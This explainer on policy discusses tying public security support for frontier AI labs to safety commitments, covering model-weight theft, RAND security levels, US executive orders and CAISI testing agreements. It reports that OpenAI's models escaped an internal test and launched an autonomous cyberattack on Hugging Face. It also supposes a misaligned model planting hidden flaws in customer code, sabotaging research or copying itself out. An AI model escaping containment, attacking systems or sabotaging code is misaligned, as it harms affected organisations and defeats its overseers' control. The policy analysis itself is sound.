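# Tying Public Security Support for AI Labs to Alignment and Safety Commitments

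## What does it mean to tie security support to safety commitments?

Frontier labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Rival states have strong reasons to steal or sabotage what these companies build, and a number of national security writers now urge governments to help protect it. Security support means this kind of public help, in money or in kind. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want Washington to treat the security of American labs as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision.

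Help that valuable gives a government bargaining power. It can attach conditions, meaning things a lab must do or refrain from doing to get or keep the support. Some conditions would concern only security, such as a duty to fix weaknesses that government testers find. Others would require the lab to make its models safe as well as hard to steal. The dispute is over whether governments should go that far.

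A condition on security support is weaker than a law because it binds only the labs that accept the support, and a lab can decline if it finds the terms too burdensome. How much a government can ask therefore depends on how badly the lab needs the help, which depends in part on what the lab stands to lose. If a lab accepts the terms and then breaks its commitments, the government can stop the support or recover what it has already given (a clawback).

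### Model weights and security levels

Training an AI model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, whereas running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Besides the weights and computers, a thief needs only the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, and may be able to infer that from the weights. Training costs have since grown to hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier model, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage.

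The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, described a test of this in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. His group removed the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published, for a few hundred dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a thief would also have no reputation or business to protect.

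The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing Meta and the French company Mistral. The lack of documented thefts is weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

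Weights are not a lab's only secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the know-how behind better models, which is harder to contain because a short conversation can give some of it away. But the weights are where most proposals start, and RAND's scale for protecting them has become the common yardstick. Each level names the attackers that a system can probably withstand:

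- **SL1:** amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
- **SL2:** professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disloyal employees.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies.
- **SL5:** most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

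RAND's requirements rise faster at the higher levels, from two independent layers of security at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, the weights stay on a completely isolated network except when the model is in production use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard written with security staff from the labs, compares the attacker at this level to a thousand people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

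The leading labs appear to be well short of it. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Anthropic disputed this, saying RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair objection to the exact rating but a weaker one to the general picture, since Anthropic said in its own August 2026 risk report that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws. Ladish's informed guess in early 2024 was that most labs were between SL2 and SL3.

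### Why a lab may spend too little on security

Labs already have reasons to guard their model weights, which are among their most valuable property. The argument for public action is that the public needs more security than labs' own interests would lead them to provide. An essay in the Institute for Progress (IFP) collection *Launch Sequence* gives two grounds for this argument.

A company bears only part of the harm from a security breach. Suppose a foreign state plants a backdoor in an American model and saves it for a war. The company's peacetime profits stay the same, so it has little commercial reason to pay to prevent this. Economists call a cost that falls on other people an externality.

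The other reason is competition, because strong security costs money and slows work down. Some of RAND's experts insisted that authorized access to the weights would have to be cut to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A lab that accepts such restrictions alone falls behind rivals that do not. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of a lab's budget, though he said he had no well-calibrated estimate. He thought existing incentives might get companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but no further.

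The labs' own writing offers some support for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces passages from Google DeepMind's policy on dangerous capabilities. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, the company settles on security level 2 and says that the "costs to innovation" of anything higher are probably not warranted. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends level 4 but adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole." A firm afraid of falling behind would write this, but so would a firm that had decided the protection was not worthwhile unless everyone adopted it.

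Underinvestment explains why a government might act, but not how it should. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the labs could do much more for their security and should be required to. A rule binding on every lab would remove the competitive penalty for spending on security, at little cost to taxpayers. But a rule cannot give a company things that only a state has, and the need for those things is a stronger argument for support than underinvestment alone.

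### What a government can offer

Proposals for security support mix several different kinds of help. Some save a lab money or time, while others give it abilities it could not buy.

| Kind of support | What the lab gets | What replacing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Grants or tax relief | Money for security staff, equipment and buildings | The same sum from investors or revenue |
| Faster permits | Earlier approval for data centers and their power supply | Waiting, or building elsewhere |
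| Security research | Tamper-resistant hardware, software with mathematical proofs of correctness | Years of work with chip makers and other suppliers |
| Test attacks | Intelligence agencies break in and report how they did it | Private testers, who lack the most advanced state methods |
| Personnel vetting | Government background checks and clearances | Private checks and interviews, which reach less far |
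| Threat intelligence | Warnings about who is targeting the lab and how | No full substitute, since part of it is classified |
| Secure sites | A data center built to withstand the most capable states | Tens of billions of dollars, and probably state help as well |

Secure sites would be the most expensive form of support for a lab to replace. IFP estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. It wants the government to own them and public-private partnerships to run them, much as such partnerships run the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. Even a lab with that much money would struggle to secure such sites alone, because the plan also calls for the military to help with physical security and for intelligence agencies to do counterintelligence work.

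Threat intelligence and vetting cost far less to provide, but a lab cannot buy an equivalent. In *a blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI counts access to classified intelligence and secure computing environments among the federal capabilities that no private company can replicate. For vetting, Thiergart and colleagues designed a private scheme with five tiers, the upper ones requiring interviews with the employee and with references. They describe it as the closest the private sector can get to government clearances, and leave open whether it is strong enough for SL5. Labs can partly substitute for government test attacks by hiring good private testers, but the quarterly exercises that IFP proposes would use physical intrusion, insider credentials and advanced state techniques that commercial testing cannot copy.

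Grants give a government the least leverage over a lab that can raise money elsewhere, because they are the easiest form of support to replace. Permits are a doubtful case for a different reason, which is that faster approval counts as security support only if the data center being built is secure. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), which noted that a January 2025 executive order had opened federal sites to AI data centers, called for faster permits in order to get more of them built.

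### Security and safety

Security means protecting a model from spies, thieves and saboteurs, while safety means protecting people from the model. Alignment is the part of safety concerned with making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Safety also covers harms that alignment in this sense doesn't prevent, such as an obedient model helping a customer build a weapon.

A lab that has reached SL5 can still endanger its customers, even if no foreign service can copy its model's weights and no bribed employee can carry them out of the building. The model could pick up a goal in training that nobody intended, and slip hidden flaws into the software it writes for paying customers. The lab's security wouldn't prevent this harm, because it reaches customers through the model's ordinary work.

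AI models that nobody stole have already caused harm. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping an internal test (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Policy documents also distinguish theft from other sources of harm. The framework for legislation that Anthropic (2026) published in June lists the unauthorized removal of weights as one kind of critical safety incident and lists harm that arises in other ways separately.

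The two goals do depend on each other. Theft can undo safety work, since whoever steals a model can strip out its safeguards and has no reason to follow the developer's cautious plans. A misaligned model can also be a security problem, because it works inside the lab, often with wide access, and might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues class this as a distinct form of insider threat and expect defenses against it to overlap substantially with defenses against states. That seems right for escape, since a network with no outside connection blocks both a spy trying to get in and a model trying to get out. But it would not stop the flawed code in the example, which left by a permitted route, and the draft standard so far contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned models. Security spending therefore improves safety, but only against certain dangers.

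### Three positions on conditions

On one view, the government should help labs with security **without conditions**, because a theft would hurt the whole country. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* comes close to this view. It calls for shared intelligence, a lead agency, an industry center for exchanging warnings, and detailed but voluntary security guidelines. The only requirements it suggests the government consider are for models that companies store or train abroad.

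**Security-only conditions** require a lab that accepts help to use it to improve its security. The lab might have to reach a given security level by a set date, fix the flaws testers find, screen its staff and block foreign access, but it would have no obligations to the government about how its models behave. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, calls for many of these measures for the riskiest models, including government-audited data centers and government-vetted staff, and describes the public spending as "strategic co-investment." However, the proposal would impose these measures through regulation rather than in exchange for support, and it would also require safety evaluations for models of intermediate risk.

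**Safety conditions as well.** The lab would accept the security terms and also make promises aimed at harm from the models themselves. Most of the ideas for such promises come from debates about laws that would bind every lab, so arguments for them do not transfer automatically to a deal that a lab may refuse. People discuss three more than any others:

- A safety framework is a company's document saying which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what safeguards each one triggers, and the condition would oblige a lab to have one and follow it.
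- Whistleblower protections would, in the version that *Radical Optionality* recommends to governments, let employees report risks to public safety or national security without fear of reprisal.
- A spending requirement would commit the lab to put a set amount of money, staff or computing power into alignment research.

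## What have past proposals asked of AI labs in return for public help?

For about six months in 2025, US policy attached both security and safety conditions to public help for AI companies. President Biden set these conditions in Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), which he signed six days before leaving office. President Trump revoked it in July. The order offered federal land for data centers, not protection from spies, so its lessons apply to security support only by analogy. It is still a good place to start because its drafters had to turn general aims into lease terms.

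### Federal land at full price

The order directed the Defense and Energy Departments to each look for at least three sites on their land where a private company could build a data center for training frontier models. Companies competing for the sites had to describe the training they planned to do there and propose security measures, including rules on access for people and materials. The departments had until June 30, 2025, to announce the winners, and the data centers were meant to be fully operational by the end of 2027.

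The leases carried no subsidy. A winning company would pay fair market value for the land and cover every cost of the project, including the agencies' environmental reviews and the eventual dismantling of the site. The benefits were access to federal land and faster development. Ben Della Rocca, who led the White House's work on the order, explained in ChinaTalk's *Energy* that a company building on Defense or Energy Department land can bypass many of the state and local land-use permits that usually hold up data centers. The order also directed federal agencies to assign dedicated staff to the remaining federal reviews, help connect the sites to the grid, and aim to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025.

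Speed is worth a great deal to a company that is buying AI chips. In early 2025 IFP put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 per Nvidia H100 chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life. Electricity for each chip cost about $550 a year. On those figures, leaving a chip idle for three weeks while waiting for power wastes more money than a year of its electricity costs. Long waits to connect to the US grid cause more than 70 percent of the energy projects in line to withdraw, according to Tim Fist of IFP in rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*. A government that can shorten the wait has something to bargain with even when it charges full price for everything else.

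### What a lessee had to accept

Section 4(h) of the order listed ten terms for the leases. Grouped by aim, they were:

| Aim | Clause | What the company had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Security | (iv) | Follow federal standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security, covering model weights and other property at the site |
| Security | (vi) | Report who was financing the site and the models run there, and limit the role of anyone the departments objected to on national security grounds |
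| Safety | (v) | Sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on joint research and evaluations |
| Government use | (vii) | Give the government access to models for national security work on terms no worse than market rates, and join in regular assessments of what the models meant for national security |
| Clean energy | (ii), (ix) | Secure enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour, and explore sources such as geothermal |
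| Competition | (viii) | Plan to offer spare computing power to startups and small firms |
| US chip making | (x) | Buy a share of advanced chips made in the United States, or plan to qualify such chips for use |
| Schedule and cost | (i), (iii) | Aim to start building by January 1, 2026, and pay all costs |

The security standards in clause (iv) explicitly covered model weights, but the order did not say how strong the protection had to be. The Commerce Department was to choose among the standards then available, in consultation with the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence, and to write new security guidelines for frontier training. A lab signing early would not have known whether it was agreeing to something like SL2 or SL4. A companion provision gave the Defense Department a year to issue stricter rules, with penalties, for computing hardware on its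 sites, and required the Energy Department to impose similar rules on its own sites as far as the law allowed.

Clause (vi) was presumably aimed at foreign investors, but it covers investment from "any person" and does not mention nationality. The departments could therefore have objected to an American investor acting for someone else, and they would have had wide discretion over who could finance a lab.

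The safety condition, clause (v), called for an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The Trump administration later renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agreement would have applied to any model developed, modified, run or stored at the site, including one trained elsewhere and only run there. Its purpose was to assess "national-security or other significant risks," which is broad enough to include a model pursuing goals its developers never intended.

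The duties were much narrower than the coverage. Clause (v) required a lab to help with evaluations, but not to pass them, fix what they uncovered or hold back a model that did badly. None of the ten terms required a safety framework, whistleblower protections or a set amount of alignment research. Bidders did have some reason to volunteer such things, because the departments had to consider "safety and security measures" and the soundness of a company's management when choosing winners.

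Clause (vii) covered both safety and government use. It required regular assessments of a model's national security implications, which might reveal that the model could help someone build a weapon, but might equally show the military how it could use the model. The clause also required labs to supply their models for defense and intelligence work, so a lab that objected to military use on principle could not have taken a lease.

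Six of the ten terms had little to do with security or safety. The departments had some room to soften any of them, because the order made each one subject to their legal powers and their view of national defense and the public interest.

### How the conditions ended

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14318, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). One sentence of it revoked Biden's order. The White House gave its reason in a fact sheet published the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), complaining of "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements."

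The complaint about climate is accurate. Besides the two clean-energy clauses, Biden's order made energy and water efficiency a criterion for choosing winners and told the Energy Department to draft rules for reporting the greenhouse gas emissions involved in building data centers.

The complaint about DEI has much less support, and "pages" is an exaggeration. The order contains no requirement about the diversity of a company's staff, owners or suppliers. The closest provisions are criteria favoring good wages, apprenticeships and union agreements; consultation with Native American tribes and local communities; and a preference for choosing at least one group of smaller companies. The labor criteria also refer to standards in an earlier Biden order on jobs, which could have introduced a diversity element.

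Neither complaint concerns the security standards or the evaluation agreement. The White House did not explain in the fact sheet or the new order why it ended them. The new order contains no equivalent requirements and does not mention model weights, model evaluations or CAISI. Its security language is general. Leases on military land are "subject to security and force protection considerations," and agencies looking for existing funds to offer must act consistently with national security. The departments could still write stricter terms into a particular lease, but they were no longer instructed to.

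Trump's order meanwhile expanded the help, keeping the offer of federal land and adding an initiative that could provide loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives. A data center could qualify if it needed more than 100 megawatts of new power or if its sponsor had committed at least $500 million. The order also presumed that federal funding would not trigger environmental review if it covered less than half of a project's cost, on the grounds that an agency paying that little lacks substantial control over how the company uses the money. This may discourage agencies from attaching conditions, since supervising a project closely might trigger the review.

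The episode shows that conditions are fragile when they rest on an executive order alone, especially one that serves many aims. A president who objected to the energy rules could remove the model-weight rules too by revoking the whole order. Trump could instead have amended the order and kept clauses (iv) and (v). Their loss was either a choice or an oversight, and it is unclear which from the two published documents.

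### Security in exchange for power

Fist and Arnab Datta had proposed a different trade a few months before the revocation. In the last part of an IFP series on AI infrastructure, they called for Special Compute Zones, regions where the government would help companies build clusters of AI chips drawing at least 5 gigawatts, about 50 times as much as the largest clusters of the time. The government would speed up permits and help finance new kinds of power plants. In return, the companies that built, ran and used the data centers would have to invest in enough security to defend against the most sophisticated attackers.

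Fist and Datta want to offset the competitive disadvantage of strong security with something labs value more. They think faster access to energy is the most valuable benefit the United States can offer, and that it would make strong security "a sensible commercial decision."

If labs underinvest in security because they bear only part of the harm from a theft, they will also undervalue security support offered as a reward, even support that no private firm could sell them. A lab may accept burdensome terms in exchange for a power plant but refuse the same terms for threat intelligence. In the Special Compute Zones, accordingly, energy is the reward, and security support helps companies keep their side of the deal.

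It would be unrealistic to demand that AI companies withstand the best state hackers without government help. Fist and Datta list existing standards that companies should meet, including the strictest level of the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors and the government's high-impact baseline for cloud services. But they concede that these standards are incomplete and not well targeted against the most capable attackers. Under their proposal, intelligence agencies would close the gap by advising companies on their weaknesses, attacking the data centers as a test, screening staff, and helping to guard chip shipments. Defense and Energy Department experts would help with design.

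Fist and Datta welcomed Biden's order as a first step but found three gaps in it:

- **Permits and equipment.** Federal land frees a company from many local rules, but building there triggers the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Fist and Datta saw no comprehensive plan to speed this up, and no remedy for shortages of equipment such as gas turbines.
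- **Clean power.** The order accepted gas plants only if they captured at least 90 percent of their carbon emissions, which Fist told ChinaTalk was not achievable in the time available. He and Datta expected natural gas to supply a large part of the power in the near term.
- **Security.** They judged the requirements too weak to stop adversaries from stealing the most important AI technology.

The objection about permits and equipment is somewhat harsh. Biden's order provided for a single environmental study of AI data centers in general, so the work wouldn't have to be repeated at each site. It also allowed the Energy Department to buy transformers to encourage manufacturers to expand. But it left out the Defense Production Act, the tool that Fist and Datta favored. That law lets a president move orders for defense needs to the front of a supplier's queue, and Fist and Datta argue that it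 might also allow agencies to waive some environmental reviews.

Their security objection is more persuasive, although they do not say where the requirements fell short. Biden's order relied at first on available standards, which they surveyed and found inadequate. But the order also called for new guidelines written for frontier training, and it was revoked before anyone could judge how strict those would be in practice.

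Fist and Datta asked the Trump administration for a new order that would address all three gaps. The July order did part of this by easing environmental review, dropping the clean-power rule, and making projects for gas turbines and coal equipment eligible for support. But it removed the security requirements they had wanted to strengthen.

The plan would have two weaknesses even if a government adopted it in full. First, strong security would stop putting labs at a competitive disadvantage only if all the main rivals joined, and a lab that finds electricity elsewhere can stay out. Second, Washington can ask only so much of labs before it drives data centers abroad. IFP itself reports that Gulf states were courting AI companies with cheap fuel and sovereign wealth.

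The other weakness is that vetting could make it harder for labs to hire. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Fist for ChinaTalk, said that American labs need to employ Chinese nationals to win, and that counterintelligence checks on every AI graduate from Berkeley would leave the country without an AI industry. Responding to a related worry, Fist said he expects labs to use their most powerful models internally before releasing them, so fewer people and systems would need protecting at first. He also expects thieves to get most models eventually, but thinks delaying them is worthwhile. On that view, a government might ease the hiring problem by limiting strict vetting to staff with access to the newest models.

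The zones come with no safety conditions, so a lab could meet every term of the deal and still release a dangerous model to the public.

### Building the tools before setting the terms

A condition is useless if nobody knows how to meet it. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a *Launch Sequence* essay by Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on model weights, draws on this point and proposes a two-to-three-year national effort to develop the technology and methods that SL5 requires. The National Security Council and the White House science office would lead the effort. For example, the Pentagon's research agency would work on software that can be mathematically proven free of certain flaws, and the Commerce Department would map the supply chain for AI hardware part by part.

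Nevo calls the aim "optionality," meaning that the country would be able to protect its AI systems at SL5 and could decide later how widely to do so. Adoption could be "required, incentivized, or undertaken voluntarily," depending on how urgent the need became. He argues that preparing does not in itself slow AI progress, which makes it easier for a lab or a president worried about competition with China to support. Waiting would be risky because if national security came to depend on these systems tomorrow, the tools to protect them would still be years away.

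The plan does place one obligation on labs, which would have to quickly fix any critical flaws found in the intelligence agencies' quarterly test attacks. So a lab whose systems the government judged strategically important might have a binding security duty while the larger question of adoption remained open.

A government loses bargaining power once it releases a security technology widely. After it has published a method for hardening software or licensed a tamper-resistant chip design to manufacturers, it can hardly withhold the benefit from a lab that refuses its terms. It could still control access to secure sites, because it would own them. Nevo suggests starting with small prototypes that can run models but not train them. Among other uses, they would house, in an emergency, a model that turned out after training to need the highest protection.

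In such an emergency, a lab would badly need the government's help and might accept almost any condition. But the government would also be desperate to protect the model from theft, so it could not credibly threaten to leave it exposed during negotiations. Agreeing on terms before the first model was moved in would avoid this standoff. Nevo does not propose any terms, so a government that followed his plan would have to add them.

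*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a private effort with the same goal. The group, led by Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, brings labs, data center companies and governments together to find and fill the gaps. Its organizers think that on the present course SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research. If they are right, a policy of building first and choosing later may delay the choice until after it matters most.

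### Compulsion or good will

Two other proposals address safety directly, but in opposite ways. The older, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), would compel the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture under the Energy Department or another civilian agency. They would agree on safety protocols, disclose their plans in confidence and work together on alignment research.

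The venture would sort research into three tiers, modeled on the safety levels of biology laboratories:

- **Green** covered low-risk work, including nearly all commercial products of the time, which could carry on as before.
- **Orange** covered models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4. A company building one would have to disclose its plans, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the model weights private.
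- **Red** covered the riskiest training runs, which companies could carry out only in secure government data centers with no connection to outside networks.

The isolated data centers would serve both security and safety, but the proposal emphasizes safety. Researchers would provoke deception and power-seeking in models to see how the models fail. The proposal also calls for spending several billion dollars to train models larger than any company could then justify commercially, so that the government could learn of dangers years early. The Foundation admits that this might itself produce a runaway superintelligence, but prefers to take that risk under controlled conditions.

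Under the proposal, companies would receive money for research and access to facilities, but they could not turn the arrangement down, and the disclosure rules for riskier work would apply to every AI company under US jurisdiction. The essay doesn't identify a law that would allow the government to do this, which is a serious gap because it also proposes to keep the project outside the usual regulatory process. A voluntary version, inferred from the proposal but not included in it, would be easier to set up. It would require labs to agree to the joint alignment research before they could use the government's secure data centers.

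*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) takes central control further than earlier proposals. It examines a scenario in which the US government directly controls the development of AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive areas, and identifies seven safety features for such a project. The government would then have little reason to attach conditions to its help, because it would be setting rules for itself.

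Buchanan and Collins (2025) rely on cooperation instead in *The AI Grand Bargain*, an essay in the November/December 2025 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Ben Buchanan was the White House's special adviser on AI under Biden, and Tantum Collins directed technology and national security on the National Security Council. Buchanan discloses that he now advises AI companies, including Anthropic, which would benefit from the help the essay recommends.

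Under their bargain, the government would help labs with energy, foreign talent and security. Officials would make it possible to build power plants on reasonable timelines, though companies would pay for them. They would welcome skilled immigrants, on whom the industry depends heavily. One study the essay cites found that 70 percent of top AI researchers based in the United States were born abroad. The government would also give labs intelligence about foreign hacking, help vetting international staff and guidance on security procedures, as it already does for defense contractors.

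In return, companies would help the military and intelligence agencies adopt AI and help officials understand it. The essay also includes a condition that covers only security, under which companies that work directly with the government on national security should meet strict standards like those for other defense contractors. A lab that received threat intelligence without doing such work would apparently owe nothing specific in return.

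Buchanan and Collins treat safety as a project shared by the government and the labs. They praise CAISI's voluntary testing, including work with the Energy Department and Anthropic on whether models contain dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons, and want both sides to put more time and money into it. But they do not make security support depend on this testing. Biden's order demanded more, since a company leasing federal land under it had to sign an evaluation agreement.

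Relying on good will has advantages, because the companies hold most of the expertise and a lab that wants to cooperate will show testers more than one that is meeting a contract. But voluntary testing can stop when a lab comes under commercial pressure, which is when it is most useful. Buchanan and Collins seem aware that good will may not be enough. They expect "constant renegotiation" as the technology advances, and say that if a single user could one day cause a catastrophe with AI, the government would have to consider sweeping regulation. They also compare AI to the American railroads of the 1800s, for which the government organized permits and also imposed rules on air brakes and the coupling of cars, rather than asking for these measures in exchange for help.

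Buchanan and Collins also support the limits that Biden placed in 2024 on the government's own use of AI, including those against domestic surveillance and human rights abuses. They consider these limits essential to winning developers' trust. A lab negotiating over security support might reasonably ask for similar assurances before letting intelligence agencies into its buildings.

Of all these plans, only Biden's order made safety work a condition of help that a lab was free to decline.

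| Proposal | What the government gives | What it asks of companies | Any safety condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14141 (January 2025) | Leases on federal land and faster permits, at full cost | Security standards, screening of investors, model access for the government, clean power, US chips, computing for small firms | Yes: an agreement on research and evaluations |
| Executive Order 14318 (July 2025) | Federal land, faster permits, possible loans, grants and tax incentives | Mainly that the project be large or important enough to qualify | No |
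| IFP's Special Compute Zones | Faster permits, energy finance, help with security | Security able to withstand the most sophisticated attackers | No |
| Nevo's security sprint | Security tools, test attacks, secure sites | Quick repair of critical flaws; adoption of the tools left open | No |
| Foundation for American Innovation's Manhattan Project | Secure data centers, research money | Joint alignment research, disclosure, audits, private weights | Safety duties, but by compulsion |
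| Buchanan and Collins' grand bargain | Easier energy building, foreign talent, security help | Help with national security uses; strict security for companies doing that work | No: testing stays voluntary |

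## What do governments offer and ask for in 2026?

The US government's current dealings with frontier labs began in April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that a new model, Mythos, had hacking abilities that the company judged too dangerous to release to the public. By early August the government had announced testing agreements with three more companies, issued an executive order, forced two Anthropic models offline and agreed on a secret framework with the leading labs. Officials now often see the most powerful models before the public does, but they have offered the labs comparatively little protection from spies.

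### What the June order gives a lab

One stated aim of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2, 2026), is to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. But the order does not mention model weights, and most of its security instructions concern computers outside the AI labs, including those of the military, civilian agencies, rural hospitals and community banks.

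The closest thing to security support in the order is a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 30 days to set it up with any AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to join. It is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and get patches out. Labs benefit in the same way as any other company that runs the affected software. They may well contribute more than they receive, because the work requires models that are good at finding flaws, and the labs own the best ones.

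Two other provisions of the order might help labs a little. The Attorney General must prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, though this is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service. The White House budget office must look for grant money for AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. A lab might win such a grant, but the money would pay for a product rather than the lab's own defenses. The order does not offer labs staff vetting, classified warnings, test attacks or secure sites.

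The order's main provision for labs is a voluntary review of new models. The NSA director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model," using a classified test of its hacking abilities and advice from other agencies. A developer can ask for this decision during development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners," whom the developer and the government choose together. The partners get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses. Because the 30 days end when the partners receive the model, the public may wait longer than a month.

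In return, the developer may learn how the government rated its model, and it has a say in choosing the partners. The government's access is also subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. These requirements mostly guard against a risk that the review itself creates by giving more people access to the model, though they resemble security support. The order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a lab that wanted a remedy for a leak would need a separate contract.

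A developer that takes part must give the government access but little else. It does not have to fix problems the review finds or hold back a model that does badly. The NSA's test is limited to cyber capabilities, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone design a pathogen or pursued goals its developers never intended. The evaluation agreements in Biden's 2025 order on federal land were meant to cover other significant risks too.

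### The CAISI agreements

CAISI tests models under separate agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic entered the first of these in 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, as its parent agency, NIST, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that the two older partnerships continue under updated memoranda.

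CAISI evaluates models before and after release and does related research. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models not yet released. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do when it does not refuse. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

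The labs gain some expertise that they could not buy. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes evaluations by CAISI and the national laboratories that use classified data to measure chemical and biological risks. Because these evaluations test what a model could do to other people and don't involve attacks on the lab's own network, they don't show whether a spy could steal the weights. The joint research might help more with that, since NIST wants it to advance AI security, but the announcement gives no details.

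NIST says the product improvements that result from testing are voluntary. The announcement mentions no duty to delay a release, follow a safety framework or spend money on alignment.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review with developers. On August 3 a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). Officials went over the design the next day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. The companies agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

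The White House does not plan to publish the document. It did not let people at the August meeting scan or photograph it, so even the companies involved are relying largely on memory, according to a September Axios report, *Scoop* (2026). Most public knowledge of the terms comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. The main source is an August 4 Axios report, also titled *Scoop* (2026).

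| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Must labs take part? | No | Text of the June order |
| How long does the government have the model? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Text of the June order |
| Which models are covered? | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks; neither term has a clear definition | Unnamed sources |
| When should a lab submit a model? | As close to release as possible | Unnamed sources |
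| How is the model protected during review? | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Unnamed sources |
| Who reviews it? | Officials from several parts of the administration | Unnamed sources |
| Must labs publicly report incidents that happen before release? | The framework has no process for this | Unnamed sources |
| Who are the trusted partners, and can foreign governments qualify? | Unclear | Unnamed sources |

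The limits on employees' access are the most interesting item for anyone designing conditions, but the reports do not make clear whose employees they cover. Nolan takes them to mean the lab's own staff. If so, the framework contains quite a strict security condition, because a lab would have to restrict its own use of its best model for up to a month. If the limits apply to government employees, they instead protect the lab. The storage and logging rules are ambiguous in the same way.

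Excluding open models makes sense if the aim is to prevent theft, because anyone can already download their weights. It makes less sense as a safety measure, because an open model can help an attacker as much as an equally capable closed one, and its developer cannot withdraw it after release.

The lack of incident reporting also matters more for safety than for security. Axios connects it to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models. None of the reported terms would require a lab to adopt a safety framework, protect whistleblowers or do alignment research.

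### Why critics call it licensing

The June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license, and the White House calls the framework voluntary. Adam Conner (2026) nevertheless describes a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an earlier article for his think tank, the Center for American Progress, he argues that the government now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. A licensing agency would decide the same things, but Congress has passed no law giving the administration this power.

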